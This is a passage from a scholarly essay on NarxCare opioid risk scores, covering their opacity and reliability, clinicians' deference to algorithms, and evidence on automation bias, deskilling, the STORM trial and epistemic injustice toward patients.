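| Dispensing record | Each prescription, prescriber and pharmacy | Whether the patient took the drug |
| Daily opioid dose | The whole calculation | Very little |
| Narx Score | The prescriptions behind it and the fixed weights | The state's current reference tables |
| ORS | Whether the listed inputs are true of the patient | The coefficients, the scaling rule and the data on deaths |

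Only the record shows which pattern of prescribing lies behind a Narx Score, so a physician has to look there anyway. The score then adds little beyond a ranking against other patients. With the ORS, the record leaves the main question unanswered, because a list of prescriptions does not show how likely a patient is to die.

### An emergency department at night and a planned visit

The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, worried that people in highly computerized workplaces might become so dependent on their tools that they could no longer think for themselves about the right thing to do. He called such a workplace an epistemic niche. Rooksby summarizes his four conditions, which together are sufficient for one:

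- Inscrutability: nobody can monitor, or keep track of, everything the computers are doing.
- Pressure: the user must decide, has very little time and cannot get expertise from outside.
- Error: the system may contain bugs, a faulty model of the world, or weaknesses that testing has missed.
- Opacity: because of the other three, users cannot question the system in the ways they would normally use to find out whether an expert is reliable.

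Suppose a man arrives in an emergency department at three in the morning with severe back pain. Nobody there has met him, and his ORS is 620. Suppose also that a woman has a planned visit with the doctor who has treated her chronic pain for eight years, and her ORS has risen to 620 since her last appointment.

In both cases the score is inscrutable, but the doctor can check the record. The cases differ most in how much pressure the doctor is under. The emergency physician has to do something about the man's pain soon, and presumably cannot reach his usual doctor or the state's administrator at night. Still, the physician can read the list of prescriptions in a few minutes, and can treat the pain under observation without committing to send the man home with a month's supply. The woman's doctor has time to call another prescriber, or can leave the dose alone until the next appointment. The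 extra time allows the doctor to check the record and learn about the patient in other ways, but a doctor could not calculate the ORS even with a free week.

A pharmacy's typing mistake, a wrongly linked record or a model that fits present-day patients badly can make either patient's score wrong. The woman's doctor is better placed to notice an error. If her score rose because her usual pharmacy ran short and she had to try two others, the doctor may well know about it. In the man's case, the same history would look like pharmacy shopping. The scores are also opaque. A physician who doubts a colleague's opinion can ask for the reasons and see how the colleague handles an objection. Neither patient's doctor can question a score this way, although the woman's doctor could at least write to the company.

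The night shift meets all four conditions with respect to the score, though there is some doubt about how strong the pressure is. The planned visit does not meet the pressure condition. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic niche" more loosely, applying it to highly digitised clinical workplaces in general, which would cover both visits.

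Rooksby doubts that the niche is special. People usually cannot cross-examine the experts they rely on, and experts make mistakes, so inscrutability and error are features of ordinary dependence. Rooksby treats opacity as a consequence of the other conditions, which leaves time pressure as the only real addition. By this standard, one could be "enslaved" (van den Hoven's word for dependence inside a niche) to one's car mechanic or even one's glasses.

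This is persuasive about the record, which a physician with enough time could check, but less so about the ORS. A customer who doubts a mechanic can take the car to another mechanic, and Hardwig likewise describes laypeople checking one expert by asking others. With the ORS, a statistician who has the data can test the scores against outcomes but cannot inspect the formula that produced them, so the formula is inscrutable even to someone with the relevant skills.

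### Is a partly published formula still opaque?

Whether Bamboo Health has published enough to avoid the "black box" label depends on what the physician wants to know. From the published information, a physician can learn which facts about the patient went into the score and make a good guess at whether using fewer pharmacies would lower it. For the ORS, the physician cannot work out how much the score would fall, confirm that the software computed it correctly, or judge, without the data on deaths, whether treatment for addiction deserves to count as heavily as it does.

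*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses Burrell's classification of opacity. An algorithm can be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because its users lack technical training, or because machine learning at a large scale is too complex for anyone to follow. The ORS is opaque mostly because the company keeps it secret. It is a logistic regression, which is very simple by current standards, and a physician could run it in a spreadsheet if the company released the coefficients and the scaling rule.

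The Narx Scores are closer to being open, since only the state's current reference tables are missing. But a physician cannot tell from the score which group of patients was used for comparison. A *Narx Score Tutorial* on a website for Virginia's program traces the score to one study of more than five million patients, whereas the company now describes a comparison with patients in the same state.

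Bamboo Health (2023) announced in a slide presentation that its newer display lists the key factors behind a patient's ORS. The list helps physicians catch errors, since they can see when a factor is untrue, but it could also reassure people more than it should. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that an apparent explanation can make people trust an AI system's output even when its content is random. NarxCare's factors are presumably accurate, but they only explain how the score was produced and don't show whether it predicts danger well.

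If the model's coefficients were released, a physician could confirm that the software had calculated a score correctly, but would still need to know how often patients with that score come to harm. Publication would mainly help researchers and health systems, who could run the exact model on their own patients.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for transparency is misplaced. Durán and Jongsma defend a view called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). The view adapts an older theory of knowledge, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. On this view, a physician is justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program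 that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are entitled to believe that a dose is right even if they cannot follow the calculation.

The view has a good deal in its favor. Physicians use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, reports a similar argument from London, another writer on the subject, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and that nobody fully understands lithium even now. Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations of complex algorithms often come from a second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. (This objection doesn't touch the ORS, which would need no second program to explain it.)

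Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of an algorithm's reliability from the earlier work: checks that the program computes correctly and matches real data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful or unsuccessful use, and expert judgement. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) broadens the list and insists that high predictive accuracy is not sufficient. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It separated the two groups very well, with a c-statistic of about 0.95. Durán argues that even this accuracy would not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal because of the shape of his mouth.

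The ORS does poorly on these indicators. Outsiders cannot verify the calculation, and the validation results are weak or come from the company. The most heavily weighted input changed between the two versions, although the company fitted both to deaths from the same years, which is a reason to suspect that some results are artefacts of the model. NarxCare's years of use in many states count as a history of success only if somebody has recorded what happened to the patients. The narcotic Narx Score does better because independent researchers tested it in pharmacies and endorsed it as a first screen. Computational reliabilism would therefore support modest use of the narcotic score but give little support to the ORS. It requires a lot of evidence, so it does not excuse Bamboo Health from publishing more.

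Being right "most of the time" is also a weak standard when the event is rare. If one patient in a thousand dies of an overdose in a year, a program that declared every patient safe would be right 99.9 percent of the time but useless. *Grounds for trust* defines justification for beliefs that can be true or false, and a score of "620" is neither until someone turns it into a claim, such as "this man is likely to overdose". Bamboo Health denies that the ORS predicts this. If that is correct, the score gives a physician no forecast to believe, justifiably or not.

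Even a reliable forecast would not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for justified treatment. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To be safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. An accurate warning about opioids leaves at least as much undecided. A physician could respond by prescribing naloxone, seeing the patient more often, offering addiction treatment or reducing the dose, though a reduction may itself do harm.

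A score also has to be reliable for the patients at hand. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) makes generalizability central, treating opacity in medical machine learning as a problem partly because it can stop a model from working well beyond its original setting. The ORS was fitted to one state's deaths from a decade ago, so relying on it for a patient elsewhere now requires fresh evidence that it is reliable there. Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to transparency than their title suggests. They argue that their view does not require it, but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

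Funer adds that there is always a gap between statistics and an individual, who may be an outlier. Physicians bridge it by interpreting the figures in light of what else they know about the patient, and they have the standing to give advice because they can explain the reasons for it. Requiring them to explain every instrument they use may ask too much, but it seems fair to ask them to explain why a particular result should count in a particular case. The woman's doctor can tell her that she has used three pharmacies and why that might matter, but cannot explain why this gives her a score of 620.

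### Can a score be an authority?

Grote and Berens (2020) describe a dermatologist who makes one diagnosis while an algorithm returns another with similar confidence. The dermatologist cannot examine the algorithm's grounds, so has no good way of deciding how much weight to give its diagnosis. Grote and Berens think deferring would seem reasonable, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, but they also think the uncertainty threatens the clinician's authority.

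Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that this places clinicians and algorithms on too similar a footing. Their hypothetical patient is 75, with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The algorithm recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, who has heard about the patient's bad experience with these drugs, prefers to watch and wait. The guidelines allow either choice. The doctor and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, so both might be partly right.

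The case for deferring is even weaker with NarxCare. Bamboo Health did not train the ORS on experts' opinions of patients, and it did not train the Narx Scores at all. The score and the physician's judgment also usually concern different questions, since the physician is deciding whether this patient should have this drug, which the ORS does not address.

Some philosophers would go further than Grote and Berens and let an algorithm's output replace the user's reasons altogether. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this position AI preemptionism. On this view, if a source is more reliable than you are, mixing its answers with your own opinion will make you wrong more often, so you should adopt its answers outright. Lange rejects the conclusion. A doctor who discards his or her own reasons in favor of an unexplained output has no reasons left. Even a superior source can also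 miss something the user knows, and an opaque one gives users few signs when it has gone wrong.

Lange proposes that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others. Lange's practical rule is that users should defer to a system of proven superiority unless the case lies outside the area for which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not use. This rule is a little at odds with the proposal, because under it users either defer or hold back, with little guidance on how to weigh the output against their own reasons. Lange also concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities.

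Others deny that software can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, however accurate they are. A person who has mastered such a system can form a "hybrid" with it, and this combination may deserve the authority. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, points out that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably don't have. The ORS, a regression with ten inputs, clearly has no such intention. It is better compared to an instrument, so it is sensible to ask who calibrated it, on what data, and how recently.

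Even if the ORS could be an authority, Lange's fourth exception would still apply to almost every patient whom a physician knows. The woman's doctor has eight years of evidence that the score leaves out, including her diagnoses. The emergency physician has much less evidence about the man beyond his score of 620, and may be more tempted to defer to it. But the score is no more reliable when a physician knows little about the patient, and the physician can read the man's prescriptions on the same page.

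## Loss of independent judgement: what it consists in and what studies show

Suppose the emergency physician sends the man with back pain and an ORS of 620 home without an opioid. An observer could not tell from the decision alone whether the physician had exercised independent judgement. The physician may have read the man's prescriptions, examined him and refused for good reasons. It would be automation bias if the physician had intended to prescribe, but saw the score and dropped the plan without opening a record that would have explained it. Or the physician may have seen the 620 before meeting the man and interpreted everything he said in light of it, which psychologists call anchoring because an early number holds later judgements close to it. Deskilling would take longer to develop. A physician who has always had a score to look at might no longer be able to assess such a patient without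 one.

Each of these losses needs its own kind of evidence. To show automation bias, researchers have to give people an output known to be wrong and compare their decisions with decisions made without any output. Following a correct output proves little, since the person might have reached the same answer alone. Anchoring concerns timing, so researchers would test it by showing everyone the same score and randomizing whether they see it before or after forming a view. To show deskilling, researchers would have to measure unaided performance before people start using the aid and again afterwards, preferably alongside people who never used it, because skills and caseloads change over time anyway.

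A physician can change their mind about a prescription without losing independent judgement. For example, one who learns from the database that a patient filled an oxycodone prescription yesterday should reconsider writing another today.

### Following a wrong output

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), the experiment closest to everyday prescribing, tested 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study on a simulated prescribing system. Each student read nine short patient histories, each with a list of drugs to prescribe, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three of the histories, correctly flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and flagged a safe drug instead for the remaining three. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. They could open a standard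 drug reference from the same screen and were told to believe it if it disagreed with an alert.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which students missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which students withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts made the students worse at both tasks than they were alone. But students working alone missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions, and correct alerts prevented most of those errors, so whether alerts help overall depends on how often they are wrong. By a rough calculation from the published rates, alerts would reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions missed as long as they were wrong in fewer than about 59 percent of cases, but students would withhold more safe drugs than they did unaided once alerts were wrong in more than about 4 percent. This assumes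 that students react to alerts in the same way however reliable the system is. A system can therefore prevent many dangerous prescriptions and still deprive many patients of a drug they need. This is a concern with opioid scores because almost no one with a high ORS will die of an overdose.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to a real clinic, because the participants were beginners, no patient could come to harm, and the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them. Real systems fail less often, but Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on highly accurate automation and so were worse at noticing when it failed. They also expected interruptions and longer patient histories to make students rely on the alerts more, but found no such effect. They suspect that the longer histories were not hard enough, and that the half-finished orders on the screen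 helped students pick up where they had stopped. Interruptions and complex histories might still increase reliance in an emergency department at night.

Experience helps, but doesn't seem to protect physicians fully against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

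A newer experiment used a percentage, which is closer to a risk score. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. The estimate agreed with expert opinion in one version of each case and differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77 percent of cases when the estimate agreed with expert opinion and 45 percent when it didn't. In cancer cases, their rate fell from 92 to 48 percent. The rate hardly changed (91 and 89 percent) among residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

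Both radiology studies compared wrong advice with correct advice. Because correct advice presumably helps, these comparisons probably exaggerate how much worse people do with wrong advice than with none. The results for experts also differ: wrong advice misled Dratsch's most experienced radiologists but not Atman's senior residents. Atman's result is weak evidence that training solves the problem, because each group had ten residents and the estimates were often wildly wrong.

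Teaching physicians about AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan. According to Sánchez, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and they could choose whether to consult a language model on six written cases. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The effect occurred despite the 20 hours of teaching, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

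People can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. NarxCare poses a similar danger when a patient in trouble has a low score, or a 000 that only means missing data.

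Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as an AI's or a human expert's. If that is right, "automation bias" is partly a name for how people take advice when they are unsure, whether or not it comes from a machine. A score in a state database differs from other advice in its reach, because every physician and pharmacist the patient visits can see the same misleading number.

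### Seeing the number first

A physician may see NarxCare's scores beside the vital signs before the patient has said anything, so anchoring is an obvious worry. The experiments on wrong advice do not show whether seeing the scores first matters. The residents in Atman's experiment saw the risk estimate together with the case, so nobody knows whether those who went wrong abandoned a view of their own or never formed one. In Lyell's experiment, the alert appeared only after a student had entered a prescription, but the student was working from a list and may not have thought about the drug before the alert appeared.

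*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to clinical practice. In this randomized simulation, physicians received spoken AI suggestions during the consultation, while they were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. The researchers report a sign of overreliance. Attributing it to timing would require comparing early suggestions with the same suggestions given after the physician has committed to an opinion.

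Asking physicians to form a view before they see a score may also have a drawback. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent. One explanation the researchers offer, but did not test, is that physicians held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. If that is true, forming a view first would protect physicians from bad scores but also make good ones less useful. That loss would matter little for the ORS, whose published accuracy is poor, but more for the prescription record, which often contains facts the physician needs.

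### Skills after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. As Sánchez reports, they compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

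The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall in detection rates was, in their view, "a genuine change in behavior". The researchers were surprised that rates fell more in centers that started with higher ones. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a center that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of what it installs.

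The decline could have other explanations. The computer scientist Venet Osmani told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have changed, because once some procedures used the AI, the ones without it were no longer a full cross-section of the clinic's work. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group cannot rule out that other changes in those months caused it.

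A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
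|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While it was on, the AI helped the inexperienced group. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its initial level. Six endoscopists did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two did about the same.

In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with 31 percent lower odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with anything from a fall in the odds of about 24 percent to a small rise. A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a moderate one remains possible. Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian study left out the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to overlook.

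The Polish endoscopists were using AI on some patients in the same weeks that researchers tested them on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this difference could reconcile the results, because vigilance may drop while AI is available and recover once it is removed. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word for the Polish result, which is closer to a lapse of attention than to a lost ability.

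### How much carries over to opioid decisions

In all of these experiments the right answer was known, and participants could usually have found it, Lyell's students in the drug reference and the radiologists in the image. A physician who has read the prescriptions has no comparable way to check an ORS of 620, so "automation bias" doesn't quite describe relying on that score. A Narx Score mostly restates the prescriptions shown beside it, so relying on one is much closer to what the experiments tested. Philosophers disagree about whether automation bias explains the wrong done to patients at all.

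Scores also differ from the alerts in these experiments because they don't recommend anything. Physicians can ignore even explicit advice about opioids. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* reports a randomized trial covering 22,616 patients with acute pain who were new to opioids, in which a guideline appeared on the screen after a clinician had ordered an opioid. The clinicians went ahead with 394 of the 447 orders, or 88 percent, and opened the list of alternatives only 13 times. The figures don't show which prescriptions were justified, so the clinicians may have been right. But the trial strongly suggests that clinicians don't simply obey whatever appears on the screen. The guideline appeared after the decision, however, whereas a NarxCare score in the patient's header appears before it, and this difference could matter a good deal.

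Overriding a guideline and overriding a high score both give the patient what the patient asked for, but a physician who overrides a high score also leaves a record of prescribing after a warning. The laboratory experiments had no licensing boards or lawsuits, so they can't measure compliance that comes from fear. An experiment that counts only decisions would record such compliance as bias.

Deskilling is the hardest of these losses to apply to prescription monitoring, because one must first identify the skill that could be lost. A physician who decides that a patient is telling the truth about pain seldom finds out whether that was correct, whereas an endoscopist who spots a growth can have a laboratory check whether it was an adenoma. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* gives some idea of how physicians reach such decisions. Researchers showed 95 physicians a patient with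 sciatica who asked for oxycodone. In interviews afterwards, 52 brought up drug seeking, but only two concluded that it was the most likely explanation. Of the other 50, 34 said that the patient had seemed truthful and 13 mentioned how well they knew the patient. Most prescribed an opioid.

A patient's apparent truthfulness is weak evidence, and physicians who rely on it have little opportunity to learn how often they are wrong. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* said they found it difficult to tell patients in pain from patients seeking opioids to misuse, especially in emergency departments, where they don't know the patient and have little time. The prescription record probably improves on physicians' judgement of patients they don't know, and that judgement seems too unreliable to count as a finely tuned skill that a database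 might ruin.

The woman's long-term doctor has more to lose, having learned over eight years of visits how she describes her pain, what happened when her dose last changed, and which other problems tend to accompany a bad month. NarxCare does not do this work, so the doctor has no reason to stop doing it. The doctor is more likely to lose skill at reading the prescription table. A physician who looks only at the three-digit number could become slower at telling an irregular supply from a messy but harmless history, though that skill should be fairly easy to relearn. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

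Asking physicians would not settle whether their judgement has suffered. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small test of an interview guide, most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although deskilling and automation bias came up as possible risks. The interviews were not about opioids, and people who have slipped into following a system are probably the least likely to notice. Physicians also cannot easily learn from experience that a score is poor. Sánchez cites a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, as they do with the ORS.

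### What physicians do with monitoring data

Studies of prescription databases avoid some of these difficulties because they observe actual prescribers. The most direct method is to ask a physician for an opinion about a patient, show the physician the database record, and ask again. Baehren and colleagues (2010) and Weiner and colleagues (2013) both did this in emergency departments. In both studies, some physicians prescribed less than they had intended after seeing the record, while others prescribed more or gave an opioid they had meant to withhold.

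The increases matter because the databases can also help patients, which people often overlook. A physician who suspects drug seeking and finds an empty record has a reason to drop the suspicion. Without the database, the patient would have had to rely on seeming truthful.

This design provides only limited evidence about loss of judgement. The physicians had to commit to a view before they saw the monitoring data, which may have protected them from anchoring. They were also responding mainly to a list of prescriptions rather than an algorithmic score, as Baehren's study came out in the year that James Huizenga devised the first scoring algorithm. Finding out whether the changed plans were better would require following the patients to see whose pain went untreated and who came to harm.

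*Effect of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program on Emergency Department Opioid Prescribing* (Gupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2021) compared prescribing across the emergency department of one academic hospital in Pennsylvania before and after the state's program started in August 2016. Before then, 51.3 percent of the emergency patients who reported pain received an opioid prescription, and the rate fell afterwards. But opioid prescribing was falling in much of the country, and federal guidelines urging caution had appeared a few months earlier. Because the study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, it can't separate the program's effect from other influences on prescribing.

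*Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing (2025)* reports a randomized trial, led by Adam Sacarny of Columbia University, of 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who prescribed controlled drugs but had no working account in the state's database, or searched it rarely or never. According to the trial's registration, *E-mails to Nudge Safer and Better-Informed Prescribing of Risky Drugs*, clinicians who do not use the database write 32 percent of Minnesota's opioid prescriptions.

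The researchers sent a third of the clinicians up to two emails about the state's legal requirements and another third up to two emails about the clinical benefits of checking. The rest got no emails. Within 60 days, 11.8 percent of the clinicians without emails had taken the step an email would have urged, such as opening an account or searching more often. The legal emails raised this share by 26.5 percentage points and the clinical ones by 14.2. The pressures on prescribers help explain this difference. The effects lasted at least seven months, and clinicians also searched more often for patients with a history of risky prescriptions.

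The trial found no significant difference between the groups when it combined five measures of opioid prescribing that goes against guidelines. But it can't rule out that the database affects what physicians do. Even the legal emails changed the habits of only about a quarter of the clinicians who received them. If that quarter had cut their risky prescribing by a tenth, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 3 percent, which is easy to miss. The measures also would not detect a change in a physician who refused one patient and reassured another. And some clinicians may have opened an account to satisfy the law and then prescribed as before.

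The result is mildly encouraging for independent judgement. If opening the database made physicians abandon their own views entirely, a trial of this size should have shown some sign of it. However, the emails changed whether clinicians looked at the database but not what it showed them, so the trial gives no direct evidence about the effect of scores.

### STORM and the patients selected for review

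The strongest evidence that algorithm-directed care can help patients comes from the Veterans Health Administration's tool, STORM. Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (2022), report a trial in all 140 of the administration's medical centers. In 2018 the administration ordered each center to set up multidisciplinary teams to review the treatment of every patient on opioids whom STORM labelled "very high" risk. At first the label applied to the top 1 percent, whose predicted chance of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year was above 16.56 percent. The administration then extended it to the top 5 percent, whose predicted chance was above 6.09 percent, and randomly assigned each center to make the change in February or August 2019.

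Centers changed over at different times, which allowed a comparison known as a stepped-wedge design. Patients between the top 1 and 5 percent received the label and a mandatory review only at centers that had already changed over. The study included 44,042 patients, 11,845 of them under the wider mandate, and followed each for up to 127 days.

Among patients under the mandate, 29.8 percent had a documented case review, compared with 4.2 percent of other patients. They also received an average of 0.5 more protective measures, such as a naloxone kit, a drug test or a suicide safety plan. After adjustment, their odds of dying from any cause were 22 percent lower (odds ratio 0.78, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94).

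This result is impressive but calls for caution. Slightly more patients died under the mandate (6.9 percent) than without it (6.7 percent), and the benefit appears only after adjustment for calendar month, medical center and patient characteristics. The design requires some adjustment, because the unlabelled patients mostly come from earlier months and death rates change over time, but the finding depends on that adjustment being right. Strombotne and colleagues also added death as an outcome after the trial had started, and they describe it as exploratory.

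The trial's planned outcomes showed no benefit. It tracked nine kinds of serious event, including overdoses, falls and suicide-related events, and the adjusted odds of having any of them were practically identical in the two groups. The estimate for opioid overdose was slightly higher under the mandate, with a wide margin of error. One possible reason is that patients under review saw doctors more often, so their records captured events that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This would not affect the count of deaths, since the administration records them all. But if the program prevented deaths without preventing overdoses, suicide attempts or accidents, it is unclear which causes of death it reduced.

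The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the reviews alone. With 6.9 percent of patients dying under the mandate, an odds ratio of 0.78 implies that about 8.7 percent would have died without it. The mandate led to roughly 26 extra reviews per 100 patients. If those reviews accounted for the whole effect, every 15 of them prevented one death within about four months. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, it would take nearly 60 reviews to prevent one death. Few medical interventions are that effective. The label itself may have made clinicians more careful with patients who never had a formal review, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

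A later analysis of the same trial covered 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. In this group, by contrast, patients at centers that had already widened the mandate were more likely to die within 90 days than patients at centers that had not (odds ratio 1.74, with a wide confidence interval of 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who were prescribed opioids before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds ratio was nearly 6. In *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, a commentary on the analysis, the physician Rastegar suggests that clinicians may have stopped or reduced patients' opioids too quickly, or that centers lacked the means to support people with a new diagnosis.

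That would be a serious and predictable harm if teams treat a risk label as a reason to stop the drug. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial. Reviewing more patients may change who gets diagnosed, so newly diagnosed patients may have differed before and after the change. The figure for patients who stopped opioids comes from an analysis that the researchers devised afterwards, and physicians may stop prescribing because a patient is already very ill. About 1.4 percent of the whole group died within 90 days, so these ratios are based on fairly few deaths.

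The Veterans Health Administration randomly varied the wording of its order, adding language about oversight and accountability for some centers. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) expected these centers to do better, but *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* reports no difference in serious events or deaths. Patients at the centers without the added language were more likely to get a review.

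STORM is an example of a model that is used to select which patients clinicians should review, while leaving the clinical judgement to them. The teams had to look at each patient's prescriptions, risk factors and existing safeguards and decide whether to change anything. A high score therefore brought the patient more clinical attention from more people, whereas a high ORS in an emergency department could easily lead to less.

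Every center in the trial had the STORM dashboard from the start, with risk estimates for patients in both groups, and the randomization changed only the label and the duty to review. The trial therefore did not test whether showing clinicians a score is a good idea. It also did not compare patients chosen by the model with patients chosen in a simpler way, such as by dose, so the teams might have done just as much good with a list drawn up by a nurse.

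### The missing trial of NarxCare

No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of showing a physician a Narx Score or an ORS. McElfresh and colleagues found in 2023 that clinical evaluation was missing, and it still seems to be. It is therefore unknown whether the scores make physicians prescribe less, prescribe differently or look more closely at the record, or whether patients end up better or worse off.

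The trial would not be hard to design. All the physicians would see the prescription record, and a random half would also see the scores. To test for anchoring, researchers could delay the scores for some physicians until they had entered a plan. The researchers would need to measure untreated pain and abandoned patients as well as overdoses, since a score that reduced prescribing by frightening physicians would otherwise look like a success.

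Such a trial would have to be large because overdose deaths are rare. If one patient in a thousand dies in a year, detecting a fall of one-fifth would take about 350,000 patients in each group, and more if researchers randomized whole clinics. State databases cover populations of that size, and a far smaller sample would be enough to detect effects on prescribing. A state such as Iowa, which pays for NarxCare separately, could switch the scores on clinic by clinic in random order, much as the Veterans Health Administration did with its mandate.

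## The patient's word against the score

Even a trial of NarxCare that measured untreated pain would not show whether physicians had believed their patients. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that disbelieving someone can be a wrong in itself. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a listener gives the speaker less credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. For example, a doctor discounts a woman's account of her pain because the doctor thinks women exaggerate. She may go without treatment, but the doctor has also wronged her as someone who knows things, in this case about her own body.

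On this definition, doubting a known liar is not an injustice, because the liar gets as much credibility as he deserves. The listener must also be prejudiced, which for Fricker means holding a judgement that resists counterevidence, typically because of an emotional investment in it. Software has no emotional investments, so extending the idea to risk scores takes some argument.

### The score as a marker of trustworthiness

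*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) begins by contrasting a broken bone with chronic pain. An X-ray can confirm the fracture, so the physician hardly needs to ask whether the patient is honest. With chronic pain, the patient's report may be the only evidence, so the physician has to decide whether to trust the patient. People make such decisions by looking for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one such marker, which put women at a disadvantage.

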